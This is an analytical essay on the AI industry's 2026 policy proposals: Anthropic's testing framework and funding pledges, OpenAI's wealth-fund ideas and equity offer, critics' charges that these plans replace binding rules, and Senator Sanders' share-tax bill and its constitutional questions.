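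The evidence that AI is already reducing employment mostly concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records of millions of American workers and found no widespread job losses. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the others. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

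The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology companies or allow for higher interest rates. It narrows when they account for education, and some of it predates generative AI, so they present it as an early indicator rather than proof that AI caused it. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had rejected AI as the explanation for an earlier version of the finding.

Other researchers have also found that the difficulty is in getting hired. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere because people take longer to find work, not because they lose jobs faster. In January, the Dallas Fed had found that fewer young people were moving straight from outside the labor force into a job in these occupations. Those who never start looking for work are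 not counted in the unemployment rate.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after they counted people who wanted a job but were not searching. If AI were shutting many graduates out of work, unemployment among them should have jumped that summer, when the class of 2026 began looking for jobs. Irwin and Brown reported researchers' estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

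AI may also reduce pay without reducing employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, estimates that real wage growth fell 6.7% in occupations that use AI heavily, with no detectable job losses. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors instead found that employment adjusted while base pay held steady. If the Apollo estimate is right, a trigger based on unemployment would not respond to the harm to wages.

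The first-tier measures fit this evidence poorly. Wage insurance and retention credits help people who have or have had a job, but the people most likely to be losing out are young and have not been hired. They could get a capital account, but it would be nearly empty, and the basic-needs payments that would suit them begin only at 10% unemployment.

Better measurement would help governments decide when to act. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to track AI-related job losses in California. Claims reveal layoffs quickly, but people who have never worked usually cannot claim, so a tracker of this kind would also need hiring data.

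### Mandatory testing on the model of aviation

Amodei used to favor lighter rules. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the worst risks would take, so a detailed law might have created useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for "more serious and binding regulation". His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software flaws. He wants rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States.

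In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes legal duties for developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which exempts universities and small startups. Developers would test for four risks:

- help with making biological weapons
- help with cyberattacks
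- loss of control over an AI system
- automated research that could make the other three worse

They would publish summaries of the results, reassess the risks at least every six months and report serious incidents to the government within 15 days.

An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would examine the developer's most capable models and full risk report, then publish a review. To keep companies from seeking out the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

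Anthropic insists that governments need a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but offers several options for how it would work. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer or bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. To guard against political abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first and bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk.

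This is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA certifies it. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator reviews a developer's periodic risk report, and nobody has to approve each new model before release. If lawmakers also barred the agency from using its own judgment, it could do nothing about a dangerous model that a qualified evaluator had wrongly passed.

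Still, the agency could stop a release, which the government's testing center could not do under OpenAI's June proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that later received one of OpenAI's research grants, called Anthropic's position "a sharply different answer" on this point.

Anthropic also opposes federal preemption unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as its own proposal. Even then, states would keep their powers over matters such as child safety, and a company that complied with the federal law could still be sued under state law.

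### Why Anthropic asks for both

Anthropic describes the two frameworks as "two sides of the same challenge". The tests alone would not protect workers, because job loss is not among the four risks they cover, and a model that could replace every bookkeeper in the country might still pass.

Competition is a reason for binding rules in both areas. A company that delays a risky model, or persuades its customers to keep their staff, may lose business to a less careful rival. Anthropic therefore wrote that voluntary action by companies cannot replace government action that applies one standard to all of them. Amodei also argued that AI will become too powerful to entrust entirely to companies or to governments, and that both need checks on their power.

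Anthropic asked for enforceable duties on itself the same day it published its economic plan, so critics cannot fairly describe its program as money in place of rules. They can still argue that it would have that effect. Neither framework depends on the other, and Congress could create the accounts, which give voters something, without requiring the tests. Anthropic did not make its support for the accounts conditional on the tests. Its conduct on actual bills, including a draft of its own that leaked in October 2026, is better evidence of its motives than the frameworks are.

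### The money Anthropic has pledged

Anthropic has committed $350 million, of which $200 million will pay for outside research, mostly in grants of $5 million to $30 million, according to *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers could run randomized trials of capital accounts, or pay people a livable income for several years and study how they use their time. They could also hold a "fire drill", rapidly expanding a training program across a state to see whether it still works. The fund will also support comparisons of taxes on profits, capital gains and computing, some of which Anthropic might have to pay.

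The other $150 million is for Claude Corps, which will place 1,000 people early in their careers at nonprofits for a year. Each fellow will earn $85,000, and the first 100 were due to start in October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is spending $150 million to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits*. At least 400 host organizations will each receive $10,000 and free credits for Claude. The fellows gain paid experience at a time when entry-level jobs may be scarce. They help the hosts use Claude, as Anthropic's *Program overview* explains, so the program also brings the company new users.

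Anthropic has not promised the public any of its shares or named a tax rate it would accept. It says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" and would help fund the policies it recommends, but gives no amount. The company was worth $965 billion in June (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*), and its pledges come to about 0.04% of that. A 5% stake in Anthropic, the same share of itself that OpenAI reportedly offered the government, would have been worth about $48 billion.

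Anthropic's founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but they will decide where it goes. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, told Gamboa that "the fox can't guard the henhouse" and that the public should therefore define what AI companies owe.

Critics also object that the plan protects Anthropic's business. Schmalbach, a software developer, argues in the blog post *Anthropic's AI Jobs Paper* that AI companies profit now while taxpayers pay for unemployment benefits and training, and any redistribution comes later. A reputation for responsibility also helps Anthropic sell to banks and governments. Windfall Trust likewise concluded that the government would pay for the damage. It suggested that Anthropic could show that its plan is a commitment rather than "cheap talk" by sharing equity with the public when it lists on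 the stock market. Anthropic filed confidentially for the listing in June.

The order of the tiers supports this objection. Public money would pay for most of the support in the first two tiers, and taxes on AI companies appear only in the third, as possibilities. Anthropic can reasonably reply that a special tax would be premature while unemployment is 4% and economists disagree about whether AI has cost any jobs. But legislators could pass the tax now and have it take effect only if unemployment rose, which is how Anthropic wants longer unemployment benefits to work. Otherwise, Congress would have to negotiate a tax during the crisis, with companies that might by then be far richer.

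## The critics' case: the plans replace binding rules

On the day OpenAI published its April paper, Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, objected that the paper's ideas would transform society and be very hard to pass. "They're not just going to emerge as an organic alternative," he wrote, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. He concluded that, on that reading, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", meaning public relations for a policy of having no rules.

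Leicht also said he would prefer the AI industry to put its campaign money and lobbying skills behind the reforms it says it wants. He wasn't optimistic, because the paper was vague and he distrusted its timing.

Other critics agree that the plans take the place of rules, but they disagree about how. Some think the plans use up time that legislators would otherwise spend on rules. Others think the plans make rules easier to oppose, or that the companies are offering money in return for lenient treatment. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

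### Crowding out

Congress can deal with only so many AI proposals in a session. A national wealth fund would probably take longer to agree on than a testing requirement, because legislators would have to decide who pays into it, who receives the money and who runs it. If they took up the fund first, developers could keep releasing models without a testing law.

Kevin Callinan of the Irish trade union Fórsa thinks this delay is deliberate. He welcomed many of OpenAI's ideas, but said a wealth fund would be much harder to achieve politically than safety standards, and that "the harder the ask, the longer the delay" (Callinan, in *Big Tech is writing a New Deal, so where is our government?*). Eryk Salvaggio, who wrote the "policymercial" essay for Tech Policy Press, thought OpenAI was avoiding criticism of its present systems by shifting attention to the problems of an imagined future.

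A wealth fund delays safety rules only if the rules can't be passed until the fund is settled. In Congress, the tax committees would write a levy on AI companies while other committees worked on testing rules. A delay becomes likely if party leaders combine the two in one bill, or if companies insist on settling the economic questions first.

OpenAI's paper was also too vague to take up much of Congress's time. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* points out that the paper named no committee, bill or likely supporters. The essay also compares the proposals to earlier efforts that failed. The 32-hour week never got a floor vote, and a wealth tax never got a committee vote although members introduced it four times. If Congress ignores these ideas again, they will not keep it from passing a safety bill.

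Congress was already slow to act on AI before the companies published their plans. Soribel Feliz, who advised the Senate on AI in 2023 and 2024, told Goldman that senators had heard all of these ideas at nine policy forums. She found the ideas sound but thought the problem was the gap between naming solutions and building ways to carry them out.

Gardels defends OpenAI by arguing that politicians had left a gap for it to fill. He accepts that readers should suspect self-interest, but finds the paper more comprehensive than anything policymakers had produced. This is a good defense of the economic ideas, but it is weaker for safety, because legislators had already written safety bills that a new agenda could push aside.

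Lucia Velasco, an economist who used to lead AI policy at a United Nations office, agreed with OpenAI that most governments treat AI as a technology problem and neglect its effects on the economy. She considered the paper useful for setting an agenda, but said that OpenAI is "the most interested party" and that the conversation should not end with the company that started it.

Setting the agenda also lets a company leave subjects off it. Paul Nemitz, a law professor and former European Commission director, noticed that OpenAI's paper did not mention antitrust enforcement or data privacy (Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*). The paper said that data centers should pay their own way on energy, but it did not propose that they disclose their energy and water use. Without those figures, the public cannot check whether households are subsidizing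 the data centers. A congressional aide who read all 20 ideas would not come across any of these subjects, so the omissions could matter more than the delay.

If the plans crowd out rules, sponsors of testing bills would lose hearings or postpone their bills while Congress works on funds. Otherwise, both kinds of bill would advance together or stall for unrelated reasons. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, within one week in June Trump signed an order for voluntary evaluations of frontier models, and reports emerged that officials were discussing stakes in AI companies. The same issue covered a new AI bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, so talk of shares did not stop legislators from proposing rules. A critic who blamed a bill's failure on that talk would have to rule out party politics and ordinary lobbying.

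### Political cover

A plan could also protect a company from regulation without taking up any of Congress's time. Many voters are worried about AI, so a company that opposes every rule looks reckless. Publishing a plan that includes audits and help for workers makes it look responsible, so it can oppose a particular bill with less political damage. A senator who votes against mandatory audits can tell voters that the industry already supports audits and that a better bill will come along. A plan can have these effects even if the people who wrote it were sincere.

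Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, thinks public fear has made it untenable for technology executives to oppose all regulation. She said in AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that their next best move is to put themselves "in the driver's seat". Her institute campaigns for AI regulation.

Salvaggio's main evidence is a comparison with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 after OpenAI and others lobbied against it. The bill included outside audits of frontier models, reports of safety incidents and a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. OpenAI's paper proposes audits, incident reports and wider access to AI. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have wanted the federal government to make such rules, or disliked the bill's details more than its aims. He also notes that OpenAI could carry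 out some of its ideas without any law. For example, it asks for structured ways for the public to influence how AI behaves, which it could set up for its own models now.

The paper also recommends that AI developers become public benefit corporations, companies with a public mission in their charters. OpenAI is already one. According to *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, such a company must consider the interests of people other than its shareholders, but no shareholder has ever successfully sued one for neglecting its mission. A company can therefore gain a reputation for accountability by adopting this structure, with little risk that a court will enforce its mission.

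But when a company opposes a bill, campaigners can quote its published position. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, called the paper "a real improvement" on OpenAI's earlier, vaguer documents. He liked its ideas on audits, incident reports and government restrictions on certain uses of AI. He hoped OpenAI would now stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies" it was endorsing, a reference to a campaign group that OpenAI's president funds. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* likewise advised lawmakers to hold the company to its stated values.

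This works better the more specific the company has been. OpenAI's call for "common-sense AI regulation" gives campaigners very little to use, because the company can say that any bill lacks common sense. Its proposal to audit a narrow set of highly capable models is more useful, because OpenAI would have to explain itself if it opposed a bill that required those audits.

OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that people should judge its views "by what we say and do publicly". It also said that it supported "thoughtful regulation" and rigorous testing, and that no outside political group spoke for it.

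Anthropic is harder to accuse of using its plan as cover, because it asked for specific duties. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company's safety proposal would tie fines to global revenue. A company that wanted only to look responsible could have proposed something that would cost it much less. Anthropic could still be using the proposal as cover if it expected Congress never to pass it, or if it worked to weaken the bills Congress did consider.

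Free-market critics read OpenAI's paper as a call for more government. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine* warned that it would entangle business with government and lead to "federal cartelization and tight regulation". Nicastro's *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, praised the parts that would remove regulations and rejected the redistribution. These objections are some evidence that the paper contains more than public relations. But they don't refute the charge that it replaces regulation, because a plan that serves as cover for avoiding regulation has to look like support for it.

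That reasoning goes too far when critics count opposition to rules as proof of bad faith and support for rules as a disguise, because then no evidence could count in a company's favor. Nemitz comes close to this when he calls OpenAI's promises largely unenforceable but also suspects that its audits would create a "regulatory moat", meaning rules so expensive to follow that only large companies could compete. Audits can keep out competitors only if they are compulsory. OpenAI would also apply them to just a few of the most capable models, so the cost would fall on OpenAI and its largest rivals, not small companies.

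Anyone can test the charge of political cover against the companies' conduct. If it is right, the companies and their allies should mention their plans when they argue against particular bills, and their support for a bill should fade once it includes penalties. If it is wrong, they should endorse some bills that have penalties, and legislators should be able to win votes by quoting the plans. Cover also works only if it persuades people. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's later offer of shares looked like a PR stunt, which suggests it did not persuade them.

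### Money in return for leniency

The most serious accusation is that AI companies are trying to buy lenient treatment. Ethan Zuckerman made a mild version of it, suggesting that a public fund might simply protect the companies, which may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit (Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). The last two motives have little to do with safety rules. A struggling company might want the government as a shareholder so that the government has a reason to rescue it.

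The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz went further, describing voluntary stakes as "AI companies bribing Trump to stall regulation" (Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*). Their rival proposal is a compulsory tax that AI companies would pay in shares, which Senator Sanders introduced as a bill in June. They argue that the administration and a company would negotiate a voluntary stake in private, and that the company would probably offer non-voting shares or a portion of its revenue. This administration or the next could cancel the contract without consulting the public. Officials could then promise favors in return without anyone outside the talks knowing.

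S. Yash Kalash of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, wrote that a company might find this attractive because giving up a small part of its shares may cost less than strict regulation, an antitrust case or a forced breakup (Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*).

Suppose OpenAI's owners believe there is a one-in-four chance of rules that would cut the company's value by 20%. Their expected loss is 5%, so giving away 5% of the company breaks even if the gift removes the risk completely. If it only halves the chance, they give up 5% to save 2.5%. As insurance against strict rules alone, the offer makes sense only if they fear severe rules and expect the gift to greatly reduce the risk. They may also value other benefits, such as public goodwill.

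OpenAI had something to gain from the offer. When news of the 5% stake broke in July, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, Axios reported, and Altman had said that the process was not quite "optimal". Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention that government directives had already forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline. Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) said that the stake could improve OpenAI's relations with the administration and head off public anger. These facts show a motive and an opportunity, but not that officials promised or gave OpenAI anything in return.

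By July, OpenAI also had a reason unrelated to safety rules to offer a 5% stake. Sanders' bill would take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, and Altman had told Sanders that he agreed with some public ownership, but not that much. The offer could therefore be an attempt to avoid giving up 50%. If so, it would still replace a binding law, but that law would be a tax.

The accusation applies to OpenAI's July offer much better than to the other proposals. The April paper named no amount that OpenAI would contribute, and Anthropic has not promised the public any shares. Critics complained in April that OpenAI was offering nothing, and in July that it was offering a bribe. A contribution set by law would answer both complaints, because the company would have to pay however officials treated it and could not offer the money in exchange for favorable treatment.

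Some critics would refuse the 5% even if it came without conditions. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that a fund of this size either depends on hype about AI or is far too small to cover the damage.

Kalash thinks a public stake and strict rules can coexist if the law says that the stake does not protect companies from antitrust cases, liability or safety regulation. These conditions would also help test the companies' motives, because a company that only wants to share its gains loses nothing by accepting them, while one that refuses probably wants something in return for its shares.

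Observers can test whether companies are buying leniency by checking whether those that give shares get faster approvals or fewer investigations than those that don't, and whether they withdraw their offers if Congress passes strict rules anyway.

### What the New Deal required of companies

American unions would rather have AI regulation than shares in AI companies. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, said that ceding equity was not necessarily part of the unions' vision for making the economy work better for workers. She placed more hope in state legislatures (Mueller, in *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*). At the federation's convention in June, leaders of its 65 unions called for significant AI regulation, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

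The rules that unions want mostly govern employers. In the spring, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and dozens of other organizations warned Congress that, without guardrails, employers' use of AI could endanger workers' rights and expose workers to discrimination (Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026)). Anthropic's testing law could block the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons, but an employer could still use a safe model to decide whom to fire. A company can therefore support binding rules on its models and still leave out the rules that matter most to workers.

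The New Deal, which OpenAI offers as a model, included rules of both kinds. Nemitz describes it as a rebalancing of power between capital and labor, and contrasts its legal obligations with proposals he calls "largely market-friendly and non-binding".

| Subject | What New Deal laws required | What OpenAI proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Employers had to bargain with the unions their workers chose (1935) | A formal say for workers, with no stated duty on employers |
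| Working hours | Employers had to pay extra for hours above a weekly limit (1938) | Incentives for trials of a 32-hour week |
| Old-age pensions | Employers and workers had to pay a payroll tax (1935) | Retirement benefits that move with the worker, with no stated payer |
| New products | Drug companies had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug (1938) | Future audits of a few models, and government evaluations that cannot block a release |

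The 1938 drug law is the closest parallel to AI testing. Congress passed it after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people. Under it, a company could start selling a new drug if officials did not object within a set time. Anthropic's proposal would similarly let the government block a dangerous release without requiring it to approve every model.

OpenAI's critics also care about who won these laws. In 1911, Frances Perkins, later Roosevelt's labor secretary, watched garment workers jump from the windows of the burning Triangle factory, where managers had locked the exits. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* recalls that she spent much of her career building the institutions that followed, while unions fought employers for the right to organize. Callinan objects that OpenAI treats people as recipients of benefits and leaves out the bargaining through which workers won them. OpenAI's paper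 uses the word "union" once. Nemitz points out that a shorter working week can bind employers without a statute. German car workers have a 35-hour week because their unions negotiated binding agreements.

Companies have sometimes accepted strict rules out of self-interest, because they feared something worse. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, whose author supports AI development, gives the examples of railroads that accepted regulated prices, a nuclear industry that accepted years of licensing, and oil companies that accepted Norway's 78% tax. AI companies could sincerely support binding rules for the same reason, so self-interest alone does not show that they want to avoid such rules.

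The history also counts against the idea that sharing money gets in the way of rules. Roosevelt signed the bargaining law in July 1935 and the Social Security Act in August. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* calls Social Security a concession to prevent revolution, but demand for rules continued, and laws on working hours and drug safety followed three years later. However, companies did not design that settlement, and organized workers were pressing for more. Even its pensions placed a legal duty on companies, since every covered employer had to pay the payroll tax. Amodei's suggested tax on AI companies would create a similar duty, and OpenAI's wealth fund would need a similar law before anyone had to pay into it.

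## Two further positions: public ownership by law, and no public stake at all

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants Congress to make AI companies hand over half their shares, ten times the portion that OpenAI reportedly offered. He rejects the companies' plans because they leave the companies in control. Free-market groups reject the plans for giving the state a larger role. They want the government to own no shares, and they oppose most of the oversight that OpenAI proposes.

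### What Sanders' bill would take, and from whom

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825) on 18 June 2026. It treats AI as a public resource because developers built their models from books, songs, computer code and conversations that millions of people created.

Sanders' bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Anthropic uses the same computing threshold in its testing proposal, but the bill reaches far beyond model developers. It would cover Nvidia, Tesla, Waymo and Dell, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). Because the revenue threshold is a sharp cutoff, a robotics company with $199 million in sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe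 half its shares.

A company would pay by creating new shares. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them all to the Treasury. An investor with 10 of the original shares would keep them but own 5% of the company instead of 10%. The new shares would come in the same mix of classes as the old ones, so founders whose shares carry extra votes could not keep control by giving the public shares without votes.

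Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would owe the fund an equal number. Suppose new investors want a tenth of the company in return for capital. Without this rule, the fund and the existing owners would each drop from 50% to 45%. With it, the fund would stay at 50% and the existing owners would drop to 40%, so they would give up more of the company to raise the same money.

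Sanders's bill uses gross receipts only to determine which companies owe the tax, which they would pay in shares. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* mistakenly objects that the bill taxes gross receipts and would take cash that unprofitable developers need for research. The bill could still reduce investment. Even Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose proposal it follows, expect investors to put less money into AI if the government dilutes their holdings.

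Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI within 90 days, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission. Google, for example, earns most of its money from advertising, so it would have to move its AI business into a company that does nothing else, shares no directors with Google and is not owned by it. The fund would then take half of the AI company and none of the rest of Google. R Street doubts that this is feasible, because technology companies have built AI into almost all their services. The deadline makes it harder still. AT&T had almost two years to break itself up after its 1982 antitrust settlement.

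Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value on direct payments or on needs such as health care and housing. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimated a first payment of more than $1,000 per person. That payment would cover a year, not a month as in Reason's headline.

### From shares to control

A small donated stake would give the public little say. Sanders wants the public to have enough votes to stop a company. He told Roll Call that Altman's idea does not go far enough because the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

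A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on each company's board. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's approval, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the House speaker draw up. Five seats would go to people who represent labor or public safety, or who have experience with large investment funds, AI or privacy. At most four members could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in a covered company, or work for one in the five years after they leave the commission.

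The fund's representatives would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Company directors normally owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but the fund's representatives could act against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it. For example, the representatives could vote against releasing a profitable but dangerous model.

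With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any shareholder decision that needs a majority, but it could not pass one alone. This works better for stopping a merger than for making a company spend more on security, because the private owners could block the extra spending.

The bill would legally require companies to transfer shares, but not to test models or report incidents. A commission that cared about safety could press for testing and reporting, but a later one could stop doing so, so the companies' conduct would depend on who held the commission's seven seats.

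In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz had proposed a milder form of public ownership, without a controlling stake. They presented it as an addition to regulation rather than a complete substitute for it. They thought owners could learn about a company's plans directly and act earlier than a regulator, who often has to wait for something to go wrong.

### Separating the money from the control

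Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) shares Sanders' aims but argues that public ownership would make the government more open to corporate influence. It cites Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. According to the article, these stakes have not made the companies greener, and Norway's dependence on the companies has held back its climate policy. It proposes sharing AI's gains through taxes instead, such as a tax on tokens or on the energy that data centers use.

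Representative Greg Casar has proposed such a tax in the House. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that it would fall on the tokens or revenue of major AI companies, at a rate that would rise automatically with unemployment. The money would create jobs in fields such as housing construction and infrastructure. Casar's tax would give the public no votes, but legislators would settle the companies' contribution before a crisis. Anthropic's plan does not settle that contribution in advance.

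The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah is more interested in control. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, doubts that the government would earn much from owning shares, because AI companies rarely pay dividends and selling shares would shrink its stake. He would give the government a *golden share*, which lets its holder veto certain company decisions however small the holder's stake. The US government already has one in U.S. Steel. He also suggests that Congress may need to treat AI companies as public utilities, as it once did with railroads and power companies, and have officials supervise their prices and services.

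Avi-Yonah also points out a political risk for any government that owns part of an AI company. If the company's products caused serious harm, voters might blame the government for not preventing it. This could make officials more careful or deter them from taking a stake.

### Whether Congress can collect a tax in shares

S. 4825 would almost certainly face a court challenge, and the Congressional Research Service also expects that companies or their shareholders may bring one. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without fair payment. The law professor Ilya Somin argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that seizing half of a company's stock is plainly a taking, just as seizing half of a house would be. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court found a taking because New York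 had made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box.

Sanders calls the transfer a tax, and governments don't pay compensation for taxes. Somin thinks the label is irrelevant, because otherwise the government could take over any house by demanding a tax payable in rights over the land. He also thinks the bill looks like a taking because one of its main aims is control. He wrote before Sanders published the bill's text, but the votes and board seats in that text support this second point.

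Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that governments have long accepted taxes in forms other than cash, and that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. They also argue that the companies would issue new shares, so existing shareholders would keep all of their shares, which would only fall in value. This last point may not persuade a judge, because an investor whose stake falls from 10% to 5% has lost half of it whether her shares are taken or diluted.

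They concede that the hardest question is whether shares are *fungible*, meaning interchangeable as dollars are. Courts are more likely to see a tax when the government collects something fungible, and a taking when it demands a specific asset. Investors often treat publicly traded stock as equivalent to cash, but no court has ruled on the point. The comparison is weaker for S. 4825 because a company would have to pay with its own shares, rather than money or another company's shares, and its shares carry votes, unlike dollars or oyster shells.

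Other signs are mixed. A tax usually applies to a broad group and pays for general public needs, while a taking usually singles out an owner or a piece of property. S. 4825 resembles a tax in that it would apply to every company above the threshold and could pay for almost anything, which favors Sanders. But it would claim one particular kind of property, which makes it more like a taking.

The other objection concerns the limits on Congress's power to tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. California has about 12% of the country's people, so its residents and companies could owe only about 12% of such a tax. Much of the AI industry is in California, so no single rate could achieve this. The requirement doesn't apply to *excises*, which the Heritage Foundation defines as taxes on enjoying a privilege, such as the right to produce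 a good.

Sanders' bill calls its levy an excise on "systemically important AI activity". In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court described direct taxes as generally those on people or property, and indirect taxes as those on activities and transactions, according to the Independence Institute's *Clearing Up the Confusion About the Constitution's Term "Direct Taxes"* (2025). A company would owe Sanders' tax because it does AI business, but what it owed would depend on its ownership. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think their version could count as an excise, but admit that its economic effect looks more like that of a property tax.

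Glogower (2024) argues that the drafters of the Constitution never meant the population rule to obstruct the power to tax, and that the Supreme Court should return to its older, narrow reading of the rule. That reading would help Sanders' bill, but the Court would have to adopt it, and the takings question would remain.

A tax paid in money on tokens or revenue, like Casar's, would avoid most of these problems. So would a donated stake, because the company agrees to give it. This is awkward for critics of voluntary deals, because the arrangement they consider closest to bribery is easier to defend in court than Sanders' alternative. Somin thinks stakes that the government obtains through pressure also raise legal objections, but he finds those stakes less obviously unconstitutional.

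### The free-market case against a public stake

Free-market critics oppose both Sanders' tax and the voluntary deals that President Trump prefers. American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* argues that a government with shares in an AI company will want that company to succeed. Officials might steer federal contracts toward the company, which could use the government's seat on its board to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. A business choosing an AI system might then ask "who do you know at the White House?" instead of which product is best.

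This argument is strongest when the government owns part of one company and not its rivals, as it would if only OpenAI gave it shares. Sanders' bill would give the government half of every covered company, so it would have less reason to favor one of them. But an owner with half of every major competitor might prefer that they not compete too hard. American law already forbids one person from serving on the boards of two competing companies. The bill would forbid the commission from coordinating competitors, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban, because the fund's representatives at every company would have the same goals. Two rivals could then make similar decisions without discussing them.

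The R Street Institute worries that if lenders expect the government to rescue a company it partly owns, they will watch the company less closely, and its managers can take bigger risks. The bill forbids the fund to bail out AI companies, but Congress could still use other money. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told investors that the government did not guarantee their debt, but the government rescued them in 2008.

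Critics also ask who would use the new powers. Somin told Sanders' supporters not to create powers they would not want their opponents to have. Republicans led both houses of Congress when Sanders introduced the bill, so their leaders would have drawn up every list of candidates, and Trump would have chosen the commissioners from those lists. The Cato Institute (2026) warned Republicans that their muted opposition to Trump's equity stakes could give progressives the control over company boards they had long wanted.

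The Competitive Enterprise Institute extends the argument to OpenAI's paper. It objects to what it calls *entanglement*, the mixing of business and government until neither disciplines the other. It argues that research grants, testing centers, standards boards and public-private partnerships tend to help the few companies large enough to take part. A later administration could also use the same bodies to impose its politics on AI systems. On this view, OpenAI's plan would do harm even if the company were sincere.

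The institute also doubts that OpenAI's temporary safety net would end, because government programs seldom do. But the extra unemployment benefits that Congress created during the pandemic expired in September 2021.

### Disentanglement as an alternative

The Competitive Enterprise Institute would limit what the government can do with AI and leave the companies mostly alone. Federal agencies would use less AI themselves, stop subsidizing favored technologies, and shield fewer contractors from liability. The law would forbid warrantless surveillance with AI. The industry as a whole would face no rigid standards, and Congress would stop states from over-regulating it. The institute's analysts expect insurance, contracts and competition to contain the risks.

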